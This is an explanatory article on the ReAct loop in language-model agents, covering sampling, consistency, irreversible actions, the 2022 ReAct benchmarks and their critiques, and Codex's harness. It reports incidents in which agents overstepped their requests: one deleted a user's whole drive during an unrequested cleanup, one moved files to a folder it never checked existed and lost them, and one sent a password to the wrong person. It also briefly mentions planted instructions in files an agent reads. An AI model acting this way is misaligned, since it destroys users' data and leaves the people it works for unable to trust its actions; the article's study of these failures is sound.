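# The ReAct loop in language model agents: how it works, where it fails, and what happens when its actions cannot be undone

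## What a language model agent is, and what makes an action irreversible

A language model agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that the text it produces causes actions and the results of those actions become its next input. Companies use these agents to fix software, answer customers and analyse data. Many follow the ReAct pattern, in which the model writes out its reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and repeats the cycle. The pattern dates from experiments in 2022 and takes its name from "reasoning" and "acting".

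An agent may act differently when given the same request twice, and some of its actions can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a message that someone has since read. Either problem is easier to manage alone. A chatbot that varies its wording rarely hurts anyone. A payroll program sends money that would be hard to recover, but an engineer can test it beforehand and expect the same behaviour on payday. An agent with access to the payment system can also send money that would be hard to recover, but it may not behave as it did in testing.

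### How text becomes action

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed list of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token on the list. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and software called the decoder picks one token. The model then repeats the calculation with that token added to the text.

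Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a simplified example in which a customer-support agent can respond to a refund request in only four ways. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. Raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. If the decoder always picks the most likely token, the agent will look up the order every time. If the decoder samples, meaning that it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, the agent will escalate the case in about one run out of five. (A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token.) The numbers are artificial, and a real model would need several tokens to spell out each option, but sampling can still change a token, and every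 later token then depends on different text. The servers that run the model can also contribute to differences in output.

A model's context is the full text it receives for one call. It includes the instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier actions, and it has a maximum length. The model only continues this text, so it cannot itself open a database or move money.

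An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, runs the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for a coding agent from OpenAI. The harness assembles the context, sends it to the model and inspects the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, the harness runs the tool, appends the result (called an observation) to the earlier text and calls the model again. If the reply is an ordinary message to the user, the loop stops. The whole sequence of reasoning, actions and observations in one run is called a trajectory. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the user receives a reply.

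### A refund request in two rounds

Hydari and Iqbal write one round of the loop like this:

Sᵣ → Yᵣ → Aᵣ → Oᵣ → Sᵣ₊₁

Here *r* is the number of the round. Sᵣ is the state: the user's goal, the conversation, any documents or memory the agent has retrieved, the tools, and the environment outside the agent, including databases and the clock. Yᵣ is the text the model produces. The harness parses that text into an action, Aᵣ, and the tool or the outside world returns an observation, Oᵣ. Together these give the next state.

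Suppose a customer writes that order A173 arrived broken and that she wants her money back. The harness puts her message, the shop's refund policy and the tool descriptions into the context. In the first round the model writes a sentence of reasoning, to the effect that it needs the order details before it can apply the policy, and then a tool call:

`{"tool": "lookup_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A173"}}`

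That text is Y₁. The harness parses it into A₁, queries the order database and receives O₁: the customer paid 40 dollars, the parcel arrived on Tuesday, and there is no earlier refund. The harness adds all this to the history, and the agent is now in state S₂.

In the second round the context is longer by Y₁ and O₁. The model reasons that the order qualifies and produces another call:

`{"tool": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A173", "amount": 40}}`

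This time the action, A₂, moves money, and O₂ is a confirmation from the payment system. In S₃, the history is slightly longer than in S₂ and the shop has 40 dollars less. One more call to the model produces a polite closing message with no tool call, and the run ends. If decoding had produced escalation in the first round, a person would have taken over and the agent might never have moved the money.

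Hydari and Iqbal distinguish the state from the context, which matters when the state changes after a lookup. Suppose a colleague on the telephone desk refunds the same order a minute after the agent looks it up. The order database, which is part of the state, now shows a refund, but the context still contains O₁, which shows none. Even if the model reasons correctly from that context, the customer will be refunded twice. A fresh lookup just before the payment would address this error, but making the model's choice of tokens more regular would not.

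The agent's closing message is also unreliable evidence of what happened. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, separates the record of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The guide also notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. A wrong refund may come from what the model wrote or from the input the harness gave it.

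### Deterministic, predictable, consistent, correct

People who distrust agents often call them nondeterministic, a word that tends to cover several complaints. A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. It is predictable if a person can say beforehand what it will do. It is consistent if it behaves similarly from run to run, and correct if it does what it should. A deterministic system is consistent as long as its inputs are identical, which is hard to ensure for an agent whose inputs include a live database. Otherwise, a system can easily have one of these properties without another.

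Excel is an example of a deterministic system that gives wrong answers. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that the program counts a 29 February 1900, which never existed, so its weekday function is wrong for dates before 1 March of that year. Excel copied the error from an older spreadsheet program, Lotus 1-2-3, so that the two would number dates alike. Microsoft has left it in because correcting it would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day. Anyone who has read the explanation can predict the error, but running the calculation a thousand times and taking a vote would not reveal it, because every run gives the same answer.

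Agents also make errors of this kind. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports experiments in which an agent took nearly the same steps on every run of some hard questions and usually got them wrong.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score an agent's consistency separately from its success rate. They run each task several times and calculate the consistency of its outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the proportion of successful runs. An agent that succeeds on every run scores 1, as does one that fails on every run, while an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

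The score is useful for judging whether an agent's failures are predictable, even though it ranks the hopeless agent above the fairly good one. Suppose two agents are equally accurate, each mishandling a fifth of all refunds. The first fails on every refund for part of an order and on nothing else, so the shop can send those cases to a person and let the agent handle the rest. If the second fails on a random fifth, the shop has no category of cases to take away from it.

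Variation can also be harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran agents repeatedly on identical office tasks and found that they often changed their search wording, date formats and message phrasing between runs, with no clear effect on whether they completed the task. For example, "Alice" and "alice" work equally well in a contact lookup that ignores capital letters. A test that required identical text on every run would fail these agents over harmless differences.

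That leaves predictability, which people tend to run together with determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* argues that for finite observers the two have no logical connection at all. Chaotic systems can follow fixed laws and still defeat forecasters, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. In the other direction, a casino cannot foresee a single spin of the roulette wheel and can forecast its yearly takings rather well. An agent whose decoder always takes the likeliest token is in something like the chaotic position. Even if identical contexts always produced identical actions, its owner could not read off in advance what it would do with a request that nobody had tried, or with an old request in new words. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models remain sensitive to rewordings that leave the meaning of an instruction unchanged.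 (They use "predictability" more narrowly, for how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.)

### Reading, changing, and failing to change back

An agent that performs inconsistently may well get the refund right on a second attempt, but by then the payment from the first attempt has gone out.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into the information it has accumulated, including its context, and the changes it has made to the world. The harness can always cut the context back to an earlier point. In the refund example, deleting everything after O₁ instantly returns the model to exactly the text it had before the second round, but the 40 dollars are still gone. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness with built-in undo, which restores the agent's own state but "cannot recall what the world already saw". A more capable model might have avoided the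 mistake, but once the money has moved, it is no better able to reverse it.

The damage an error can do therefore depends on the kind of action. Some actions only read, such as looking up order A173, opening a file, or fetching a web page. State-changing actions alter something outside the model. The wording of a command does not always show which kind it is. A database query that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading, may call a function that writes, so *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) does not treat SELECT as proof that a query is safe.

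A state-changing action is irreversible when the responsible party cannot restore the earlier state with the means it has. Irreversibility therefore depends on the party and its means as well as on the command. According to Waghmare and Sufi, the party can restore the earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state, it can write the state back without anyone else's intervention, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

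If an agent rewrites a paragraph in a private document and the old version is saved, the owner can restore it. But if a colleague has since improved a different paragraph, replacing the whole file with the old version erases her work along with the agent's mistake.

If the agent deletes the document and no copy exists, nobody can restore it, whatever their authority. But if the document was backed up last night, the owner loses at most a day's writing, even though the agent may have issued exactly the same command. If only a hosting company's staff can restore the backup, the employee on duty cannot undo the deletion on Saturday night, but the company might be able to restore the document if someone calls on Monday.

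If the shop sends a customer money by mistake, it usually has an exact record of the payment, but it cannot take the money back out of her bank account and can only ask her to return it. If the agent instead charges her twice, the shop can refund the second charge. The refund is a form of compensation, a later action that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state exactly. The customer has still spent a week without the money and may have missed her rent.

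A sent email is the hardest of these everyday cases to classify. The sender still has a copy, but that doesn't help once the recipient has read the email. Two works that grade actions on scales with several levels treat it differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Which view fits better depends on the email. A prompt correction repairs nearly all the damage if the agent announced the wrong time for a meeting, but none of it if the agent sent the staff salary list to a customer. Under the working definition, both emails are irreversible, whether or not a correction helps.

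An irreversible action is not necessarily a serious one. A thank-you note sent to the wrong colleague cannot be unsent but does no harm, while a double charge can cause a customer serious hardship even if the shop later refunds it. Waghmare and Sufi separate reversibility from severity for this reason, and a shop deciding what its agent may do alone needs to consider both.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on how much time has passed. Some mail programs hold each message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. A deleted file can be restored from a backup only until the backup expires. A public post that is deleted almost at once may have had no readers, but after an hour nobody can be sure.

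## The 2022 ReAct experiments

Until 2022, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, but it can draw facts only from its training. Other projects had models choose actions in games or on web pages, usually with little or no written reasoning about the goal. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two. Its scores are now of historical interest, but current agents still run the loop it described, and one of the failures it reported still occurs in newer models.

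### Thoughts as a kind of action

At step *t* an agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is every observation and action so far. It chooses its next action aₜ from a set A, following a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) that gives each action a probability in that context. In a household game, A contains commands such as "open fridge 1". Yao and colleagues enlarged this set to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the set of everything one can write in language. The agent may now pick either a command from A or a piece of text from L, which they call a thought. A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation. It only makes the context longer:

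cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

In the refund example, the sentence "this order qualifies" belongs to L, and the call that moves 40 dollars belongs to A. A mistaken thought does no damage by itself, but it can make a bad action more likely. In one demonstration by Yao and colleagues, a person removed a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another in a failing run of the household game, and the agent then finished the task.

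Because L is unlimited, an agent starting from scratch would struggle to learn which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that had already learned patterns of sensible reasoning from ordinary text. In the main experiments, they put one to six worked examples in each prompt without retraining the model. In each example, a person had solved a similar task and written out thoughts alongside the actions.

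### A question about the High Plains

HotpotQA is a collection of questions that each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. The agent had three actions for answering them. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name, or a list of similar titles if there was no such page. `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence on the page that contained the string, like Ctrl+F in a browser. `finish[answer]` ended the run. Yao and colleagues chose these actions over much better existing search tools so that the model would have to reason about what to look for.

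One of the worked examples starts with a question about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. A person wrote this trajectory to show the model the format. The first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find the area's elevation. `search[Colorado orogeny]` returns a definition that doesn't mention an eastern sector. The second thought is that this information is missing, so the next action is `lookup[eastern sector]`, which returns a sentence placing the sector in the High Plains.

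A search for "High Plains" then returns two regions with that name. In its next thought, the model chooses the American one. `search[High Plains (United States)]` returns a passage with the figures, and the fifth action is `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]`. A plan fixed at the start would probably not have allowed for the ambiguous name. In the loop, the unhelpful search added only one step.

### Four benchmarks

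Yao and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA and three other benchmarks. In FEVER, the agent has to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent does household chores, such as cleaning a knife and putting it on a countertop. WebShop is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real product listings, where the agent has to buy an item that fits a written request.

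The comparison prompts used the same worked examples with parts deleted. One version left out the thoughts, so the model only acted, and another left out the actions and observations, so it only reasoned. The table gives success rates in percent, and the ALFWorld figures are for each method's best prompt.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
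| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Reasoning alone, majority of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 | – | – |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Best combination of ReAct and voting | 35.1 | 64.6 | – | – |
| Systems trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored below both reasoning alone and direct answers, despite having access to Wikipedia. It did better on FEVER, where a claim may be wrong in one small detail. Given the claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010, the ReAct agent looked up the film, found that it was made in 2007, and refuted the claim. With reasoning alone, the model wrongly accepted the 2010 date.

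The best HotpotQA result came from running ReAct first and falling back on a vote among reasoning samples if the agent had no answer after seven steps. Systems trained for the two question-answering tasks, HotpotQA and FEVER, still scored far higher. They were trained on about 140,000 examples for HotpotQA and 90,000 for FEVER, according to a summary on Google's research blog (Yao and Cao, 2022).

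The vote also gives a rough idea of how many errors came from chance. If a model usually reasons correctly and occasionally makes a random mistake, taking the majority answer from 21 samples should remove most of those mistakes. On HotpotQA, voting raised accuracy by only four points, and the reference answer still did not win the vote on two thirds of the questions.

ReAct's clearest gains were in the two simulated environments. On ALFWorld, ReAct, with two examples in its prompt, beat BUTLER, a system trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of chore. On WebShop, it beat a system trained on 1,012 human shopping sessions by about 11 points but scored below expert human shoppers, who reached 59.6 percent.

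The ALFWorld figure of 71 comes from the best of six prompts. The average was 57 and the worst was 48, which was still above the best result for acting alone. Each prompt contained two of the same three worked examples, in one order or the other. Decoding was greedy, meaning that the model always took the most likely token, so the 23-point spread came from the choice and order of examples rather than from random sampling.

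### What went wrong, by hand count

Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA trajectories and labelled what happened in each. For each of two methods, 50 trajectories had correct answers and 50 had wrong ones. The figures are percentages of the correct or wrong answers.

| | ReAct | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
| *Correct answers* | | |
| Sound reasoning and facts | 94 | 86 |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 6 | 14 |
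| *Wrong answers* | | |
| Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47 | 16 |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23 | – |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 0 | 56 |
| Right answer in different words from the reference | 29 | 28 |

Looking things up led the model to invent fewer facts, but other failures largely replaced those errors. Its reasoning went wrong more often, and unhelpful search results could make it fail. The zero came from a sample of 50, so the true rate could be as high as about 6 percent. The model also invented facts in some answers that were marked correct. For example, one question asked which of two board games came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. The agent's searches returned a district of Venice and then nothing. It wrote that *About Time* was a 2013 film and concluded that *San Marco* came first, which was marked correct.

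In one common ReAct failure, the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions and could not break out of the loop. Yao and colleagues counted these cases as reasoning errors and, in a footnote, suspected that greedy decoding was the cause. Greedy decoding uses no random sampling, so rerunning a stuck agent from the same prompt would likely produce the same loop, unless the servers introduce differences.

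The ALFWorld transcripts show such a loop in a simpler agent than ReAct, one that wrote no thoughts. It picked up a knife and tried to clean it at a countertop instead of a sink. The game returned a message that nothing had happened. The agent kept going to the other countertops, coming back and trying again. In the same game, the ReAct agent wrote that it had the knife and needed to go to the sink next, and it succeeded.

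In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation, based on models working on competition mathematics, for why a model repeats a step when its context already contains the failure. Suppose the training data shows a step that makes progress 70 percent of the time and a return to the start 30 percent of the time. If the model cannot distinguish the right step from four others, it spreads the 70 percent evenly over all five, so each gets 14 percent. Returning to the start is then the most likely option, and greedy decoding always picks it. In general, if the easy option has probability *p* and the model cannot distinguish among *n* harder ones, each harder one gets (1 − *p*)/*n*.

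A model also becomes more likely to continue a pattern the longer the pattern has run. Pipis and colleagues found that one small model looped in 30 percent of its greedy responses, while its larger teacher model looped in 4 percent. Raising the temperature stopped most of the loops but did not correct what the small model had failed to learn, so its answers were still longer than necessary. These loops occurred in written reasoning, so applying the explanation to tool calls is an inference. If it holds, some randomness is a partial remedy for this consistent error.

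Some newer models still have this problem. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash repeated a call with the same arguments in 30 to 45 percent of tasks on two question sets when it worked one step at a time, but in less than 6 percent when it planned further ahead. *TIDE* (2026) reports frequent loops in most of the models it covers but negligible looping in the largest, including the Gemini series. The two papers used different tasks and measures, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

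### No real purchases

Nothing happened when the ALFWorld agent repeated itself, but a refund agent that repeated a payment could send another 40 dollars with each call. Yao and colleagues designed the 2022 experiments so that they could not cause that kind of harm. Their ethics statement explains that they limited the agents to Wikipedia and WebShop and left out dangerous actions. The agents could not edit Wikipedia or make real purchases.

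The actions on Wikipedia only retrieved text. Actions in ALFWorld and WebShop changed things, but only inside a simulation that the experimenters could restart. In one WebShop run, the agent was asked to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under 50 dollars. The version that acted without generating thoughts clicked "Buy Now" on a hundred-pack of strawberry banana crisps for 85 dollars. The run ended with a score of 0.125, whereas in a real shop someone would have had to cancel the order or return the parcel.

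WebShop calculates its score on purchase, as *G-Skill* (2026) describes, so an agent can earn partial credit for a bad purchase but none for leaving the shop without buying. A customer would usually prefer no purchase to a bad one. The success rate doesn't reflect this preference either, because it counts a wrong purchase and no purchase as the same failure. The results therefore don't show how often a ReAct agent would take a harmful irreversible action, or whether it would check more carefully before taking an action it couldn't undo.

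Some methods that raise scores on these benchmarks also depend on attempts having no lasting effects. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compared ReAct variants on HotpotQA and FEVER with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The most accurate variant retried questions and used the reference answers to decide when to stop. A deployed agent has no reference answers, and a failed attempt may already have sent a payment. Similarly, a shop could use voting to choose the most common of 21 proposed refunds, but only before issuing any of them.

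### Did the thoughts do the work?

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) questioned ReAct's gains even on the benchmarks from its original experiments. They noticed that the ALFWorld prompts always contained two solved examples of the same type of chore as the test. They suspected that the model was copying the examples and that the thoughts contributed little.

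To find out, they kept the games the same and changed the examples. One version moved all the thoughts to the beginning, so reasoning and action no longer alternated. Another replaced the thoughts with a placebo, an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. They also swapped object names for synonyms and took one or both examples from a different chore. They set the temperature to zero throughout. The table gives the percentage of games won.

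| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms for objects | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| One example from another chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples from another chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

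Three of the four models did better when the thoughts came first, which suggests that alternating them with actions did not cause the gains. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), an extended version of the work, added a comparison with no thoughts. A version of GPT-4 won 70 percent of games without thoughts and 26.7 percent with them. But GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude Opus still did better with thoughts. Claude Opus lost almost half its wins when it had only the placebo, so the content of the thoughts seems to have mattered for that model, at least. GPT-4 and Claude Opus played only 60 games per condition, which leaves a margin of error of about 13 percentage points around a score near 50 percent, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

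The drop in the bottom row is far too large to be noise, but it could have a cause other than copying. The prompt had no list of commands, so the examples were the model's only guide to what it could type. When the test was to heat something, both examples came from chores that only involved putting objects somewhere, so they would not have shown the command for heating. Even a person who understood the chore could have failed because they didn't know the command.

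The synonym test had a separate fault, which was that the substitution evidently also replaced letters inside other words. In the prompt that Bhambri and colleagues print, "open" has become "oballpointpen" and "potato" has become "saucepanato". The examples therefore showed the model a command, "oballpointpen", that the game did not accept.

A further experiment avoids both problems, so it is better evidence that the model was following the examples closely and could not extend them. Verma and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Instruct examples of putting one object somewhere and asked it to put two objects there. The examples contained every command the model needed, and the task was little more than doing the same thing twice, but the model's success rate fell from 52 percent to 9 percent.

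### Models trained to use tools

Much of this criticism concerns a way of working that agents no longer use. Developers now train models to write tool calls, and the harness supplies a description of each tool. The ALFWorld setup has changed too. In *CAST* (2026), the agent receives no further training for the game, but it sees the list of permitted commands at every turn, so it cannot fail merely because nobody showed it the command for heating.

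Output format should also matter less. In tests by Bhambri and colleagues, GPT-4o won no games because it surrounded its commands with explanations that the game could not parse. The Claude models also scored zero until the researchers told them to write only the action, but the same instruction lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1 percent. These were failures of communication between model and game, so they are weak evidence about planning.

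The 2022 experiments suggested that training would help. When Yao and colleagues prompted smaller versions of PaLM on HotpotQA, ReAct was the worst of four methods. After they trained the same models on 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct was the best, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompted version of the 540-billion-parameter model. *TAPO* (2026) reports 88.4 percent on ALFWorld for a trained model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

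Such high scores do not fully answer the objection about similarity, because that model also trained on ALFWorld. The training data, rather than the prompt, may now be what resembles the test. *CAST* describes a stricter design, in which agents train on three other games before being tested on ALFWorld and WebShop. Performance on unfamiliar tasks is more relevant evidence for a company with an unusual refund policy.

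A better format also doesn't guarantee that an agent's actions follow from its thoughts. Verma and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Instruct followed a thought with an invalid action 40 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so 80 percent of the time. Current models may do much better, but nothing in ReAct's action space, Â = A ∪ L, requires the next action to agree with the last thought. For example, an agent can write that it will check the order again and then issue the refund without checking.

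## How a current coding agent runs the loop, and where each step can fail

OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs the same loop as the 2022 agents, but its model was trained to reason before acting and to write tool calls, so it doesn't need examples of either in the prompt. Codex is easier to follow than most current agents because it works on the user's own machine and its harness is open source.

Hydari and Iqbal write the parts of a round that follow the model's output as functions, which helps in locating an error:

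Aᵣ = Parse(Yᵣ)

Oᵣ = ℰ(Aᵣ; Eᵣ)

Sᵣ₊₁ = Update(Sᵣ, Yᵣ, Aᵣ, Oᵣ)

ℰ is the outside world and Eᵣ is its condition at that moment. The model produces only Yᵣ, so a round can go wrong even if Yᵣ is sensible, for instance because a file changed or the harness dropped part of the history.

Bolin describes how Codex handles one small task. A user asks it to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project.

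### Receiving the request

The first context contains eight items, and the user's sentence is the last. The first three are a system message from OpenAI's server, the tool descriptions and a set of general instructions for the model. The fourth specifies which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. The fifth and sixth are the user's standing instructions from two sources, and the seventh gives the working folder and the command shell. The tools in Bolin's example can run shell commands, update a plan, search the web and fetch a weather forecast through an add-on.

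The model may therefore receive different inputs when two people type the same sentence, or when one person types it twice. For example, an early version of Codex listed add-on tools in an inconsistent order. Bolin mentions this bug because it made calls more expensive, but it also meant the same request could reach the model as different text. Always choosing the most likely token would not have removed that difference.

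Requests also leave out details. The one in the example doesn't specify what the diagram should show, and the user replies that the bike shed is missing, which takes one more round. An agent asked to "clear out the old orders" may archive or delete them, and a follow-up message can correct a wrong choice only if the agent archived them.

A harder problem is that a file or web page the agent opens may contain instructions to do something the user never wanted. Codex labels each message with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) to indicate how much weight the model should give it. But the model receives the instructions from the file or page in the same sequence of tokens as everything else. Although it can learn to give them little weight, nothing in the loop guarantees that it will.

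### Reasoning and the tool call

In Bolin's example, the model first returns some reasoning and a call to the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command and appends the output to the model's input, with an identifier that links it to the call. The same tool can also overwrite or delete the file, so it is hard to judge a call's risk from the tool's name.

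Reasoning often goes wrong when the model fills a gap in its information with something plausible. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects situations where this tends to happen. In one, an agent has asked a colleague for the participant list of a meeting, and the colleague asks which department organised it. The agent has no information about that. DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was Engineering, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user.

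The call itself can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues mention an agent that tried to click button 339 when the button's identifier was a339, possibly because most identifiers on the page were plain numbers. Clicking a button that doesn't exist usually does nothing, but a shell command with a wrong argument can have serious effects. Two users' reports show that the harness's format checks do little to prevent such errors.

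*Incident Report*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes an agent in Gemini CLI (Google's counterpart to Codex) that listed every required argument in its reasoning, then made the call without them. The harness rejected the call. The agent acknowledged the error but repeated it in the next round. The format check prevented any empty command from running.

The other report comes from a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. According to *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the user asked the agent to move a folder to another drive. The agent moved it and then, without being asked, tried to delete the empty original. Faulty quotation marks made the command delete everything it could reach on the main drive, about 200 gigabytes. The command was well formed, so checking that the call contained a command, the one field Codex's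 shell tool requires, would not have stopped it.

Sometimes the model gives a tool an argument that would work on a different machine but fails on the user's. *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)* describes a renaming script that was written for bash but run in zsh, where it gave multiple files the same name and overwrote them. Codex includes the name of the user's shell in the context, which should make this mistake less likely, although the model still has to use the information.

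Codex also runs the shell tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that its commands can reach. Such a sandbox could have limited the damage in the rmdir case even if nobody had noticed the bad quotation marks. However, the sandbox covers only the shell tool, and add-on tools have to enforce their own limits. An agent that can't reach files outside the project may therefore still be able to send an email. Permission prompts, which a later section covers, provide another safeguard.

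### When the reasoning and the action disagree

A user who reads an agent's reasoning before approving an action relies on the action matching the reasoning. The empty tool calls in *Incident Report* are a simple case where they don't match. One user's post is enough to show that this happens, but not how often. The harness could easily detect empty calls.

A mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action is harder to detect when the user can't see all of the reasoning. OpenAI's server returns the reasoning to the Codex harness as a short summary and an encrypted block, so an action might fit the summary but contradict the full reasoning.

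The reasoning can also match the action when both are wrong. One agent in Zhang and colleagues' collection had to message several coworkers about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to switch to Mark Johnson's conversation, but it combined a click and a name into one invalid action, so the page stayed on Mike's conversation. The agent proceeded as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. Its thought and action both treated Mark as the recipient, so finding the error required comparing them with the name at the top of the page.

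For that reason, some methods give little weight to what an agent writes about its own progress. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, break a task into requirements and record three things about each requirement *r* at every step *t*:

- βₜ(r): whether the agent's next action treats *r* as settled
- εₜ(r), internal: whether the agent's own text supports *r*
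- εₜ(r), external: whether anything returned by a tool supports *r*

Each of the three values is either open or satisfied, which gives eight combinations. The agent's action treated the requirement "Mark's conversation is open" as satisfied, but the page did not satisfy it.

Vineis and colleagues class four of the combinations as mismatches. Their scheme counts a requirement as consistent even if only the agent's own text supports it. That is reasonable if the agent has worked something out by arithmetic. But if the agent wrote "I am now in Mark's chat" before sending the password, the message might count as sound under the same rule. Requiring external support would be safer for a state-changing action.

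### An error read as success

The best-known failure of this kind happened to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Gemini CLI in July 2025. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and to move the contents to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent replied that it couldn't rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files.

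According to the AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the command to create the folder failed, but the agent issued the move commands as if the folder existed. When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo its changes, but it couldn't find the files either. It told him that it had lost his data and that the failure was irreversible.

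According to Gupta, whose explanation most press reports repeat, Windows treats moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist as renaming it. Each file therefore received the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.

This may not be what happened. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had used AI to help with the analysis. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, one commenter objected that Windows does not allow several files to be moved onto a single name. Another pointed out that overwriting would have left one file with the new name, and the listings in Gupta's log show no such file. A third said that Windows would have created the folder. It is also unclear why creating the folder would have failed, though several people suspected that it was outside the area the agent could access.

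On any of these accounts, the agent started moving files without checking that their destination existed, so the dispute matters less for understanding the agent than for understanding Windows. Listing the parent folder would have shown whether the destination existed without changing any files, and would have taken one more round of the loop.

A safer form of the move command might also have helped. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* notes that adding a backslash after the folder's name makes Windows report an error if the folder doesn't exist. A harness or instructions could require the backslash every time. The agent would then have received an explicit error instead of having to notice that something was missing, although it could have misread the error too.

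Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how often models make this kind of mistake. They ran agents in six existing test environments and looked for steps where the context contained everything needed for a correct decision. They froze the context at those steps and asked different models for only the next action. A separate model, o4-mini, judged whether the action was faithful to the instructions, the history and the latest observation. The table gives the percentage of clearly unfaithful actions for four of the models.

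| Situation | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek chat | DeepSeek reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks a question the agent can't answer | 32.3 | 37.1 | 26.6 | 42.8 |
| The last action did not have its expected effect | 38.5 | 20.5 | 45.9 | 36.5 |
| The goal is impossible | 59.3 | 45.7 | 60.0 | 34.8 |
| The instructions are incomplete or misleading | 34.8 | 20.3 | 41.5 | 5.3 |
| The history contains repeated actions | 34.5 | 32.5 | 41.7 | 21.3 |
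| The history contains actions marked as errors | 31.1 | 18.5 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| A pop-up appears | 0.0 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Overall | 33.9 | 29.0 | 36.2 | 25.7 |

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose moments at which agents tend to fail, so these are not failure rates for ordinary work. The models they tested are also well behind current ones. On a sample of 160 cases, the judge agreed with human annotators only about three quarters of the time.

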